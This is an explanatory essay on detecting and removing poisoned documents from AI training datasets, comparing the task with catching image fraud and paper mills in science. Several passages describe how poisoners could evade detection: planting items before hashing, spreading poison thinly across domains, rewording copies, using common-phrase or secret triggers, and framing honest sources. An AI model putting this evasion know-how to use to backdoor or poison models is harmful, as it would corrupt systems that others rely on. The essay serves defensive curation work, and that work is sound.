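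A valid signature can also be misleading. In September 2025 Nikon suspended its credential service after a photographer showed that one of its cameras would sign an image it had not taken. The core C2PA standard covers only the hardware and software involved, according to IPTC's *Preserving Media Provenance Metadata with C2PA* (2025). A separate extension lets named people and organisations add their own signatures.

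### Accurate records of dishonest data

As sceptics point out, these records can show who supplied an item and whether it has changed since, but not whether it was fabricated or poisoned to begin with. The 14 Poison Fountain documents in Common Crawl would pass any such check, because the archive holds exactly what the websites served. An attacker can also sign a poisoned file with a valid key.

A good record of origin narrows down when and where poison could have entered. Suppose a dataset contains 2,000 pictures from one domain, and its builders learn that a stranger bought the domain on 10 June. They had hashed 1,500 of the pictures before that date and 500 after it. The download program has already dropped any of the 1,500 that no longer match their hashes, so the new owner has not altered the ones that remain. The builders then have only the other 500 to inspect. Without hashes and dates,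 they would have to inspect or discard all 2,000. Similarly, if an original blot matches the published figure, an investigator knows that nobody altered the picture afterwards, and the remaining questions are about the samples and their labels.

Records of origin could reduce checking much more for web text. If they showed that 250 poisoned documents had to be among a million pages that changed between two crawls, ruling them out would take about 12,000 random checks, instead of 12 million for a billion pages. At ten seconds each, the 12,000 checks would take 33 hours. Builders would first need a reason to suspect that period, such as a phrase that triggers odd behaviour in a finished model and appears in no earlier crawl.

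They would also need the dates, which many dataset papers omit. In *CroissantMiner*, Arda, Yavuz and colleagues (2026) checked 602 dataset papers for the information needed to fill the 30 fields of a full Croissant record. On average, the papers contained enough for 19 fields. Nearly all gave the dataset's name and creators, but fewer than a quarter said when the data were collected. Some of the missing dates may be on the datasets' web pages, which the researchers did not count. A language model filled in 500 of the 602 records without human review.

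## Is it better to follow the source than to inspect each item?

Records of origin can also show what a bad item has in common with other items. If bad items tend to come from the same people, journals or websites, an investigator who finds one knows where to look for more.

### Other papers by the same authors

Bik and colleagues tested this on 559 of their problem papers, each with a different first author. They screened 2,425 other papers by the first and last authors, about four for each original. They found inappropriate duplication in 269 of these (11.1%), compared with 3.8% in the original survey. For 217 of the 559 original papers (38.8%), they found at least one more problem paper. If the additional papers had contained duplication at the survey's 3.8% rate, that share would have been about 16% at most.

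A few serial offenders do not seem to explain the increase. If each additional paper had an independent 11.1% chance of a problem, about 40% of the cases would have led to another problematic paper, which is close to the observed share. But authors tend to stay in one field and publish in similar journals, and examiners may look harder at people they already suspect, both of which could have raised the rate.

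An author's record still helps show where to search. For the hypothetical detector with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate, raising the base rate from 3.8% to 11.1% raises precision from 42% to 69%. But the record is poor evidence against any particular paper, since the examiners found no problem in 89% of the additional papers.

### Editors with too many retractions

*The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale* (Richardson, Hong and colleagues, 2025) looked for clusters around editors at *PLOS ONE*, which names the editor who handled each paper. The journal's 18,329 editors had accepted 276,956 papers since 2006, of which it had retracted 702.

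An editor can accept several of those 702 through bad luck, especially after handling many papers or serving in a bad year. The researchers therefore used a Poisson binomial test, which gives each paper its own chance of retraction, $p_i$, based on its year of publication. The expected number of retractions for an editor is

$$E = \sum_i p_i$$

and the test calculates the probability of getting at least as many as the editor actually had.

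Suppose an editor accepted 60 papers in a year with a retraction rate of 0.1% and 40 in a year with a rate of 1%. The expected number of retractions is 0.06 + 0.4 = 0.46, and the chance of five or more is about one in 10,000. Among 18,329 editors with the same workload, about two would reach five by luck, so a count that looks conclusive for one editor is not conclusive when we screen them all.

The researchers allowed for this with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It ranks the $m$ editors' probabilities from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which

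$$p_{(k)} \le 0.05 \times \frac{k}{m}$$

and flags the first $k$ editors. On average, no more than about 5% of the flagged editors should be false alarms.

The test flagged 22 editors for retractions and 33 for papers that had drawn comments on PubPeer, a website where readers discuss problems in published research. Richardson and colleagues also looked for authors whose papers went to flagged editors unusually often. In all, they identified 45 editors, 0.25% of the total, who had handled 1.3% of the journal's papers and 30.2% of its retracted ones. Twenty-five of the 45 had also written papers that *PLOS ONE* retracted. Members of one group, active from 2020 to 2023, sent most of their own submissions to one another. The journal has retracted more than half of the papers this group accepted, with nearly identical notices.

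The 30.2% overstates how well the method would predict future retractions, because the researchers chose many of these editors for their retractions. The test also treats retractions as independent, but a journal that investigates one editor may retract many of that editor's papers together. The figures also imply that *PLOS ONE* had retracted only about 6% of the papers the 45 editors handled, though that is some 33 times the rate for all other editors.

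Fast acceptance was a weaker sign. The researchers flagged 88 editors for accepting unusually many papers within 30 days, but found few authors who favoured those editors. One of the researchers, a former *PLOS ONE* editor, recalls that the journal at first encouraged quick decisions, so some of the 88 may have been following its policy.

### Papers that share images

Most work on detecting paper mills looks for clues in the text or structure of individual papers, according to *Identifying fabricated networks within authorship-for-sale enterprises* (2024). Richardson and colleagues instead used PubPeer reports to draw a graph in which each point (node) was a paper and each line (edge) joined two papers that shared an image.

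The graph contained 2,213 papers and 4,188 matches, in 20 separate groups of up to 622 papers. The researchers left out groups of fewer than 30, so the graph describes large clusters and not image reuse in general. They divided the groups into tighter modules and measured how widely each module's papers were spread over the years with Shannon entropy:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of the module's papers from year $k$. The entropy is 0 if all the papers come from one year and 2 if they are spread evenly over four years. In nearly every module, the papers were much more concentrated by year and by publisher than chance would explain. A paper mill would produce this pattern if it made papers in batches from a stock of images and had a reliable way into particular journals. Some of the concentration may also come from volunteers who found one duplicate and then searched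 the same journal for more.

Journals had retracted only 34.1% of the papers in the graph. In *A do-or-die moment for the scientific enterprise* (2025), Richardson writes that when people report related papers, publishers often say they will judge each one separately. But journals now mostly retract papers in batches of more than ten. The largest example in *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* (2026) is the publisher Wiley, which retracted nearly 11,000 suspected paper-mill papers and closed 19 journals over two years.

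Software can build such a graph without waiting for readers to report matches, using a technique called image provenance analysis. *Image Provenance Analysis at Scale* (Moreira, Bharati and colleagues, 2018) describes two stages. A program first retrieves the images related to a suspicious one, including pictures that supplied only a small part of it. It then works out how the images probably derive from one another. *Unveiling scientific articles from paper mills with provenance analysis* (Cardenuto, Moreira and Rocha, 2024) adapts the technique to find paper mills.

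1. **Separate the panels.** The program extracts the figures from each paper, cuts them into panels and computes an embedding for each panel.
2. **Retrieve candidates.** It finds the 400 panels of the same type that are most similar to each panel, leaving out those from the same paper.
3. **Check the matches.** It compares distinctive points with SIFT, and keeps a pair only if at least 20 points fit one alignment and the matching area covers at least 1% of either panel. After each match, it also searches among the matched panel's 40 nearest neighbours.
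4. **Build the graph.** It joins the matching panels, and then the papers they came from. For display, it keeps only the strongest links needed to hold each group together, which makes heavily copied images easy to see.

Cardenuto and colleagues tested this on 121 papers that investigators suspected of coming from one paper mill, mixed with 4,604 papers with no known problems. The program put all 121 into one group, with no other papers in it. It also flagged 21 of the 4,604, in seven small groups, mostly because they reused openly licensed illustrations with proper credit. Its precision was therefore 121 out of 142, or 85%.

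The program did this even though it was poor at matching blots. In one set of 18 reused blots, it linked only seven. But most papers contain several images, and one match is enough to link a paper to the group. If a program has a 40% chance of matching each reused image, a paper with five of them has a 92% chance of at least one match:

$$1 - 0.6^5 \approx 0.92$$

False matches build up in the same way, and a single one can join two unrelated groups. Cardenuto and colleagues also tested their reimplementation of an older matching method. It scored a perfect 1.00 for grouping the 121 papers alone, but only 0.002 once the 4,604 others were included.

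Tracing images through larger collections is becoming practical. *Efficient and Accurate Image Provenance Analysis* (Lai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports tracing one image among 10 million in an average of 3 seconds, compared with 12 minutes for the best earlier method. That is fast enough to follow up a suspicious picture, though one such system would take almost a year to trace all 10 million. The program also uses signs of compression to infer which of two images came first, since an edited copy has usually been through JPEG compression twice.

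### Building the same graph for a dataset

Dataset builders could draw a similar graph with web domains, user accounts or contributors as the nodes. The edges could stand for shared text, images or links, or for posts that appeared at the same time. Since most copying on the web is innocent, an edge should count for more if the shared feature is rare. One simple weight for the edge between domains $i$ and $j$ is

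$$w(i,j) = \sum_k \log_{10}\frac{N}{n_k}$$

where $N$ is the number of domains in the dataset, $n_k$ is the number that have feature $k$, and the sum covers every feature that $i$ and $j$ share. With a million domains, a cookie notice found on 100,000 of them adds 1 to the weight, and a strange sentence found on ten adds 5.

The example below is invented.

| Domains | Shared features (number of domains that have each) | Weight |
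|---|---|---|
| A and B | A strange sentence (10), registration in the same week (10,000) | 5 + 2 = 7 |
| B and C | A link to an obscure page (10), registration in the same week (10,000) | 5 + 2 = 7 |
| C and D | Another strange sentence (10), a cookie notice (100,000) | 5 + 1 = 6 |
| D and E | A stock photograph (1,000), a cookie notice (100,000) | 3 + 1 = 4 |
| E and F | A cookie notice (100,000) | 1 |

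A, B, C and D form a group if the builder keeps only edges with a weight of at least 5. A and D are both in the group even though they share nothing rare with each other. The builder then reads some of the pages. Nearly every page on A, B and C repeats one of a few false claims about a product. D is a newspaper with 20,000 pages, one of which quotes one of the claims to debunk it. The builder could reasonably drop A, B and C entirely and keep D.

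The weights are only a rough guide because the formula treats features as independent. Two sites built from the same template may share dozens of unusual phrases for a single innocent reason.

Grouping by source can also make a weak detector useful. Suppose the detector with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate checks 200 documents from one domain. If all are clean, it will flag about ten, and rarely more than 20. If 60 are poisoned, it will flag about 61. Each flag is weak evidence, but 61 on one domain would be very hard to explain by chance.

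This only works if false alarms are spread evenly across sources, and they were not when TraceGuard ran on clean data. A legitimate website with an unusual style could therefore look as suspicious as a poisoned one.

### Working backwards from the model

Investigators can also start from a model's mistake and look for the training data responsible. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) does this for image and malware classifiers. It argues that a single poisoned example usually has little effect, so its method looks for groups of poisoned examples.

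The method needs one input $x$ that the model misclassified and the wrong answer $y$ that it gave. It sorts the training examples into two clusters according to how each one affects the model's parameters. Then it makes the model approximately forget one cluster and measures the loss $\ell$, which is low when the model is confident in the wrong answer. If $F$ is the original model and $F^-$ is the model after forgetting, the method clears the cluster when

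$$\ell(F^-(x), y) \le \ell(F(x), y)$$

If the model is at least as confident in the wrong answer without a group of examples, those examples probably did not cause it. The method divides the remaining data again and repeats the test until it can rule out no more examples.

Across nine combinations of attack and dataset, the method's precision was at least 98.4% and its recall at least 96.8%. It took less than three and a half hours on ImageNet's 1.28 million pictures. Attempts to evade it mostly weakened the attack. When Shan and colleagues made the poisoned pictures in one attack more like clean ones, precision fell only to 95.9%, while the attack's success rate fell from 99.5% to 28.3%. However, poison made up 10% of the training data in their standard image-backdoor tests.

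Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) tested *Poison Forensics* on a harder problem in *Beware What You Autocomplete*, and it did much worse. They fine-tuned a code-completion model on 80,000 clean files and, for most attacks, 20 poisoned ones. *Poison Forensics* missed between 17% and 89% of the poisoned files, depending on the attack. Their own method, CodeTracer, missed at most 3%. It has a language model describe the unsafe behaviour in a bad completion, retrieves the 500 files with the most similar code, and has the language model judge each one.

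CodeTracer benefits from a higher base rate, as does a search of a suspect author's papers. Poisoned files were 0.025% of the whole collection, but if the retrieval finds all 20 of them, they are 4% of the shortlist, about the rate of problem papers in the 2016 image survey. Even so, in one case CodeTracer flagged 40 clean files, so only about a third of its alarms were right. Gao and colleagues give the false positive rate as 0.00, which is correct when rounded to two decimal places.

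Other methods compare the internal changes that different examples produce in a model. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) describes one that found nearly all the backdoor examples, which made up 5% of a fine-tuning set of 5,000. Methods based on gradients, the parameter changes that training on an example would cause, did poorly in the same test.

*Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) describes a gradient method fast enough for much larger datasets. It processed 939,343 fine-tuning examples in about an hour on eight graphics processors. The researchers tested it on two models that had become broadly harmful after fine-tuning on insecure code, scoring 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure training examples against the models' harmful answers. A random insecure example scored higher than a random secure one 60.4% of the time for one model and 86.5% for the other, where guessing would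 give 50%.

At the same speed, 800 processors could process 9.7 billion items, the number of documents in the Olmo web pool, in four or five days, although web documents may take longer. Accuracy would be a bigger obstacle. If clean documents outranked a poisoned one 13.5% of the time, as in the better result, about 1.3 billion of them would rank above a typical poisoned document. Such a method could help to choose among suspect sources, but it could not pick out 250 poisoned documents.

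*Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for tracing an attack directly to the participants behind it. In federated learning, many participants train a shared model without pooling their data. All of these methods need someone to notice the bad behaviour first, which may never happen if a backdoor has a secret trigger.

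### Sources that move, spread out or borrow a reputation

People who lose access to one source can move to another. Richardson and colleagues followed the Academic Research and Development Association (ARDA), an Indian business that sells guaranteed publication in a list of journals. Using archived copies of its website, they counted 14 journals on the list in January 2018, 86 in March 2024, and 188 over the whole period. Scopus, a large index of research, later delisted 13 (33%) of the 39 indexed journals that ARDA offered in 2020, compared with 0.5% of all its active journals. In May 2021 ARDA replaced a group of delisted journals with new ones.

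Delisting probably still made things harder for ARDA, since it had to find other journals that would accept its customers' papers. A new web domain costs only a few dollars, so blocking domains one at a time would do less to discourage a poisoner. Links between the old and new domains, such as a shared phrase, would be more useful than a list of blocked names.

Attackers can also spread items thinly. If they place one poisoned document on each of 250 domains, and each domain has 200 documents, the hypothetical detector would flag about 10.9 documents per domain instead of 10, too small a difference to notice. A graph could still link the domains if the poisoned documents share a rare phrase. But an attacker can reword the documents and use a common phrase as the trigger, which would add little weight to the edges between domains.

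A third way to avoid suspicion is to use a trusted source. Seventeen of ARDA's 188 journals may be hijacked, meaning a paper mill has taken over a once legitimate journal, much as a stranger can buy an expired domain. In both cases, the previous owner earned the reputation, so builders should reassess a domain after it changes hands. For comments and Wikipedia edits, scoring the account is better than scoring the domain, if the dataset records accounts.

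Popularity offers little protection either. Gao and colleagues took their code from repositories with at least 100 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, where users star projects to show approval, and assumed that an attacker would make poisoned repositories look popular.

### Guilt by association

A source's record depends partly on how closely people have examined it. Suppose 4% of the items at each of two websites are bad, and investigators check 500 items at the first and 50 at the second. They will find about 20 bad items at the first and two at the second. If they use those totals to decide where to search next, they'll keep returning to the first site and the gap will grow. Dividing by the number of items checked would show that the two sites are equally bad, but public reports of fraud rarely include that number.

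Richardson and colleagues tried to get around this when they compared several fields of RNA biology. They used published corrections as a rough measure of how much attention each field's papers received. Correction rates were similar, at 1.5% to 2.5%, but peak retraction rates ranged from about 0.1% for papers on the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9 to about 4% for papers on long non-coding RNAs. Differences in general attention therefore probably don't explain the gap in retractions, although people looking specifically for paper mills may have concentrated on certain fields.

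Judging papers by a broad category such as country is much less fair than judging them by a record of past conduct. In Bik and colleagues' sample of 8,138 *PLOS ONE* papers, those with an author in China had duplicated images 1.89 times as often as their share of the sample would predict. The ratio was 1.93 for India, 0.60 for the United States and 0.26 for Japan. Since 348 papers in the sample had duplicated images, the ratio for China means that about 8% of the papers with an author there had them. The examiners found no problem in the other 92% or so.

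If the journal had refused every paper with a Chinese affiliation, it would have avoided about 172 problem papers, lost about 1,960 others and still published the remaining 176 problem papers. A careful author can't change a national average, and a paper mill that sells authorship can recruit customers in another country. A dataset builder who scored websites by country would have the same problems, and could remove much of the dataset's text in some languages.

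An attacker can also frame an innocent source. Shan and colleagues warn of "false flag" attacks, in which an attacker crafts a misclassification so that the traceback implicates an honest data provider. In a graph of websites, an attacker could copy a rare phrase from an honest site onto poisoned ones, which would link the honest site to the group. Dates might show which site had the phrase first. Shan and colleagues say that nobody should assign blame without reliable records of where the data came from, and that a person should confirm the result before any lasting decision.

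## Which curation practices could work on public datasets?

Journals already have people confirm the problems that software flags, and some have recorded how long this takes. Those times help show which parts of the work a dataset maintainer could have time to do.

### How a journal handles a flag

The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) has employed image specialists since 2013, but they rarely caught duplicates until Imagetwin arrived in 2023. In the society's year-long trial, the ethics staff pursued only flags that a specialist had confirmed. They asked the authors for an explanation and, if necessary, the original data. They held the manuscript until they had an answer and took the hardest cases to the journal's editors.

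Chaturvedi and colleagues report that 410 of the 2,627 screened manuscripts had some image problem. Of these, 248 had duplications, 125 had unacknowledged splices and 37 had adjustments to only part of an image. Only 12 cases went to the editors, who revoked six acceptances, asked for a new experiment in three cases and accepted data from replicate experiments in three.

Resolving a duplication took about 14 emails on average, and up to 42 in complex cases. A case took an average of 1.5 staff hours before publication and up to 10 after it. Comparing an average with a maximum probably exaggerates the time saved by acting before publication, but the ratio was even larger at *Molecular and Cellular Biology*, where Bik and colleagues report averages of 30 minutes before publication and six hours after.

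On those averages, early screening saves a journal time only if more than one fault in 12 would otherwise have come to light. In the haemorrhage literature, Aquarius and colleagues found that nobody had previously flagged 231 of the 243 problem papers, so only about one in 20 had come to light. At that rate, screening might take a journal more staff time than it saves, though most of the benefit goes to readers.

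### Does screening remove bad papers or send them elsewhere?

The *Journal of Cell Biology* began screening images in 2002, after its staff noticed that someone had adjusted a single band in a blot. According to the journal's *History*, the editors have revoked about 1% of acceptances because manipulation affected the interpretation or authors could not produce the original images.

The journal's 0.3% rate in the 2016 survey comes from one problem paper in 329, according to The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing. The 95% interval runs from about 0.05% to 1.7%. Chance is still unlikely to explain the low rate, because at the survey's average rate, 329 papers would have included 12 or 13 with problems.

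Screening could explain the whole difference, but more careful authors, or more careful preparation for prestigious journals, may explain part of it. ASM revoked only six acceptances while dealing with 410 manuscripts, so the *Journal of Cell Biology* probably had authors fix many more figures than its 1% suggests. However, Bik and colleagues also found fewer duplications in journals with higher impact factors (more citations per paper), and few journals screened every image. Separating these explanations would require counting the faults in manuscripts as submitted.

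Bik and colleagues also warned that authors with problematic data might avoid strict journals. There is good evidence of this for a different fault, the use of mislabeled cell lines (populations of cells grown in laboratories). *Cell line authentication* followed 63 manuscripts with serious problems of this kind that the *International Journal of Cancer* had rejected. Other journals published 50 of them, and 45 still contained the data from misidentified cells. In five cases, the name of the cell line had changed.

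A journal with strict screening can protect its own readers without doing much for the literature as a whole. Filtering a dataset strictly has the same limit, since a poisoned page that one builder drops stays online, where the next builder can still collect it.

### Faults found after publication

By the end of July 2025, journals had corrected 55 of the 243 problematic haemorrhage papers and retracted 19. Another seven had an expression of concern, and five had a notice that the publisher was investigating. That leaves about 157, or 65%, with no public action. One journal replaced an image without saying so, and added a notice months later when the researchers complained.

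Nine of the 55 corrected papers still had problems or had new ones. In Retraction Watch's *Widespread image reuse, manipulation uncovered in animal studies of brain injury*, René Aquarius suggests that some editors had accepted replacement images without checking them. Some duplicates may also have been impossible to find until Imagetwin's database grew. A correction should therefore go through the same checks as a new manuscript.

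Even a retraction may not reach people who build datasets. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, searched for 38,422 retracted papers in peS2o, a collection of scientific papers for training language models. The search found about 12,200 of them, and for 79% of a sample of 145, nothing in the collection mentioned the retraction. Retraction notices for about 17% of the matches cited duplicated or manipulated images, which suggests that the collection contains roughly 2,000 papers with known image problems. A language model did most of the checking, and the first test of the matching method failed, although a larger test found 145 of 150 matches correct.

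Retracted papers are easy to find because a public database lists them in machine-readable form, although they are not poison. If dataset builders don't use that list to remove papers, a list of poisoned documents might not help much either.

Builders could also label faulty items instead of deleting them. Gracia showed five language models the original and corrected versions of 59 passages of EU law and asked which one applied. Without labels, the models chose the corrected version 53% of the time, close to chance. With dates and a label marking the correction, the four larger models chose it at least 99% of the time. The labels were in the prompt, however, so it is unclear whether labels in training data would work as well.

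### The recall of LAION-5B

The largest recall of a public dataset was over illegal content, not poisoning. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that he had found 1,008 live links in LAION-5B to images of child sexual abuse. LAION, the non-profit that created the dataset, withdrew it at once and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, eight months later.

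LAION (2024) describes how it found the links without opening any of them. Child-protection organisations in Britain and Canada supplied hashes for more than 16 million known images and web addresses, and Thiel supplied more. LAION compared these with hashes of its own pictures and removed 2,236 links. It could do this because it had already computed its hashes in early 2023 as a defence against poisoning, in response to work by Carlini and colleagues.

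About one link in 2.6 million was bad, a rate far below that of image duplication in papers and close to 250 poisoned documents in a billion. LAION could find the bad links because other organisations had spent years collecting examples and because the same images keep circulating. Nobody has a comparable list of poisoned documents, and an attacker can write new text for each attack. LAION's upper bound of 2,236 links applies only to material that its partners already knew about.

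LAION also had to help people clean their old copies without publishing a list of links to illegal images. It used a classifier and keywords to remove about 65 million other suspicious links, roughly 1% of the dataset. Anyone with an old copy can compare it with the new release and delete the links that are missing from the new one. The comparison doesn't reveal which links led to illegal images, because they are mixed in with tens of millions of others. A maintainer could remove suspected poison the same way, without accusing any particular website.

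### Copies and models that remain

LAION asked everyone to delete or clean their copies, but it does not report how many did. Some researchers have moved to the new version, which is the basis of *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025). Withdrawing earlier datasets did not end their use. *Multimodal datasets* (2021) cites work that found withdrawn datasets on file-sharing sites and inside newer datasets. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) notes that withdrawn datasets continue to appear in peer-reviewed papers. It also cites a study of six prominent withdrawals, three of which came with no explanation, so users could not tell what was wrong.

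Models trained on LAION-5B also stayed in circulation. Fortune (2023) reported that Thiel had called on websites to stop offering an older version of the image generator Stable Diffusion. The company Runway removed that version from Hugging Face more than eight months later, the day before LAION announced its cleaned dataset, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. People who had already downloaded the model could keep using it.

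Finding all the affected models would require records of what each one was trained on. *Mitigating Downstream Model Risks via Model Provenance* (2024) gives the example of PLIP, whose developers used 32,000 images from LAION-5B without rigorous filtering. At the dataset's average rate, 32,000 random images would have had about a 1% chance of including one of the 2,236. PLIP was therefore probably unaffected, but without a record of its training data, nobody would know to check. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) says developers have become cautious about disclosing training data, which makes it hard to tell how far current image generators depend on LAION's datasets.

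### The labour of checking flags

If people spent one minute on each of the million false alarms that a detector with a 0.1% false positive rate raises in a billion documents, the work would take

$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000\ \text{minutes}}{60} \approx 16{,}700\ \text{hours}$$

or about ten people working for a year. For the 9.7 billion documents in the Olmo web pool, it would take nearly 100 people. *Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025) calls exhaustive manual inspection infeasible for large pretraining datasets, and this sum covers only the flagged items.

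If the detector also flagged 248 poisoned documents, the reviewers would spend about 67 hours for each one they found, and they might not recognise those that look ordinary. A large AI company could pay for this much reviewing, but a small non-profit probably couldn't.

Reviewing sources instead of documents takes much less time. If the million flags came from 20,000 websites, reviewing each website for five minutes would take about 1,700 hours, or a year of work for one person. A team with only 500 hours could review the 6,000 websites with the most flags relative to their size. In the same time, it could check only 30,000 individual documents, and the detector's false positive rate would have to be about one in 33,000 to keep the number of flags that low.

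### Eight practices compared

The table assumes a dataset of about a billion items.

| Practice | Machine cost per item | Human work | Poison it could catch | How to evade it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity hashes | 32 bytes and a moment's computing | Almost none | Items that someone changes after hashing | Plant the item before hashing |
| Delayed snapshots | None, apart from the wait | Done by existing volunteer editors | Most Wikipedia vandalism | Make edits that look reasonable |
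| Deduplication with retained clusters | About 8 bytes more than ordinary deduplication | Reading the most suspicious clusters | Poison repeated with few changes | Reword each copy |
| Source review | Very little | Minutes to hours per source | Poison concentrated in a few sources | Spread it thinly or use a trusted site |
| Seeded tests | Almost none | Days to write and check test items | None directly, but the test measures what filters miss | Use a kind of poison the test didn't include |
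| Sampled expert audits | None | About a minute per sampled item | Common kinds of poison | Plant very little |
| Public reporting | None | Checking every report | Poison that outsiders notice | Use a secret trigger |
| Versioned removal lists | One lookup | Confirming items and telling users | Known poison, in copies that people update | Plant something new |

Hashes, retained clusters and seeded tests scale best, because they need little extra human work as the dataset grows. Sampled audits scale worst for detecting poison, because they need more checks as poison becomes rarer. They are still useful for estimating how much good material a filter discards.

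Several of the practices depend on one another. An outsider's report may identify one poisoned document, checking its cluster or source may reveal others, and a removal list then lets people delete them from old copies of the dataset. Even all eight practices together could miss 250 poisoned documents if each were worded differently and posted on a different ordinary website.

Source review can also rely on the wrong signals. *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026) suggests having an AI agent check whether credible papers cite a dataset, how many stars and downloads it has, and whether its averages and ranges look odd. Those checks could catch a crude fake, but attackers can inflate stars and downloads, and a few hundred planted documents would not noticeably change the averages of a large dataset.

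Public reporting works only if someone acts on the reports. *LAION-5B* (2022) offered a search tool, an email address and a form for requesting removal. According to *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), the search website is no longer accessible. When one person found their medical records through the dataset, a member of LAION replied that the website hosting the images was responsible. LAION has complained about reporting too, because it heard of Thiel's findings from a journalist one day before publication. A maintainer needs some private warning so that it can act before attackers exploit a problem, but it also needs a deadline so that it can't bury the report.

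### What open datasets document now

Recent datasets document some of these practices, though usually for other reasons.

| Dataset | What its builders document | Use in a search for poison |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo web pool (2025) | Three rounds of deduplication, with an identifier for each cluster of near-duplicates | Could link related documents |
| FineWeb2 (2025) | The size of each document's cluster | Shows how widely a text spread, but not where |
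| Fine PT-PT Web (2026) | Software that can keep and label every duplicate | Preserves whole clusters |
| RefinedGAW (2026) | Addresses and crawl dates for each unique text, and a setting that omits comments | Narrows down where and when poison entered |
| Re-LAION-5B (2024) | Picture hashes, expert removal lists and a public account of the recall | Blocks later changes and helps to clean old copies |

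Two other large text collections, *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) and *Common Corpus* (2025), select material by licence. That shortens the list of sources to review, but an open licence does not make a source safe. Wikipedia, for example, is openly licensed, and anyone can edit it.

Gupta and Passerone compare the stages of three influential pipelines for image datasets: LAION's, DataComp's and the one behind the image model DINOv2. All three filter or select images and remove duplicates, but none of the stages Gupta and Passerone list checks for deliberate manipulation.

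Publishing all this detail carries a risk because, as Graf and colleagues point out, attackers can study an open dataset's sources and run its filters on their own text. But openness also let Thiel inspect LAION-5B, which outsiders could not have done with a company's private dataset. Maintainers can publish their methods and hashes while keeping the seeded test items secret.

### A workable order for a maintainer

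A maintainer with a small team could start with the steps that are cheap and that nobody can do later.

1. Hash every item at the first download and record its address and date. Publish the signed list with the dataset.
2. Mark visitors' comments separately from the main text. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments or filtering them separately, and giving less weight to pages that accept them without an account. Marking them keeps the choice open, since some comments are useful training text.
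3. Run a seeded test of the filters and deduplication, and save the cluster numbers.
4. Drop flagged items without reviewing them all, but read a random 400. At a minute each, this takes under seven hours and shows, to within about five percentage points, how much of the discarded material was ordinary. A separate sample for each major language would show whether the filter treats one unfairly.
5. Spend the remaining hours on sources. Start with websites that have many flags for their size, domains that have changed hands and clusters with contradictory labels.
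6. Give the release a version number and a working address for reports. People used the Iris dataset, a standard set of flower measurements, for years before anyone noticed that several versions with different numbers were in circulation, according to *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking*.
7. When a report proves correct, search the item's cluster and source, add the confirmed items to a removal list, and publish a new version with the reason. Ask websites that host the dataset, or models trained on it, to display a warning.

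The first four steps would take a small team days or weeks, not counting computing, and the last would be ongoing. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoors, recommends validating data continuously and probably also monitoring what finished models produce.

### Who could run it and pay for it

LAION describes itself as a non-profit with limited resources, and it relied on its partners' lists. Most maintainers of open datasets are in a similar position. Like journals, they would pay for screening that mostly benefits other people. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* notes that companies trained commercial models on LAION-5B even though its creators advised against using it in deployed systems without careful checks. Companies that profit from free datasets are the obvious ones to fund reviewers, although a reviewer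 who depends on one company may hesitate to report a problem in its models.

Central organizations could do some curation work once for all dataset builders. Common Crawl could compare successive copies of a page and mark new comments. Hugging Face could compute hashes when people upload files and warn anyone who downloads a withdrawn version. LAION proposes a shared initiative to give dataset builders access to hash lists of illegal images. A similar body could confirm reports of poisoning and distribute removal lists, though these would be very short at first.

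Website owners could reduce how much poison reaches a crawler. Graf and colleagues found that a few platforms, such as WordPress, run a large share of the comment sections, so a change to their default settings could affect many sites. Requiring an account or limiting how fast one person can post would make mass commenting harder. Owners already have a reason to take these measures, because they also reduce ordinary spam.
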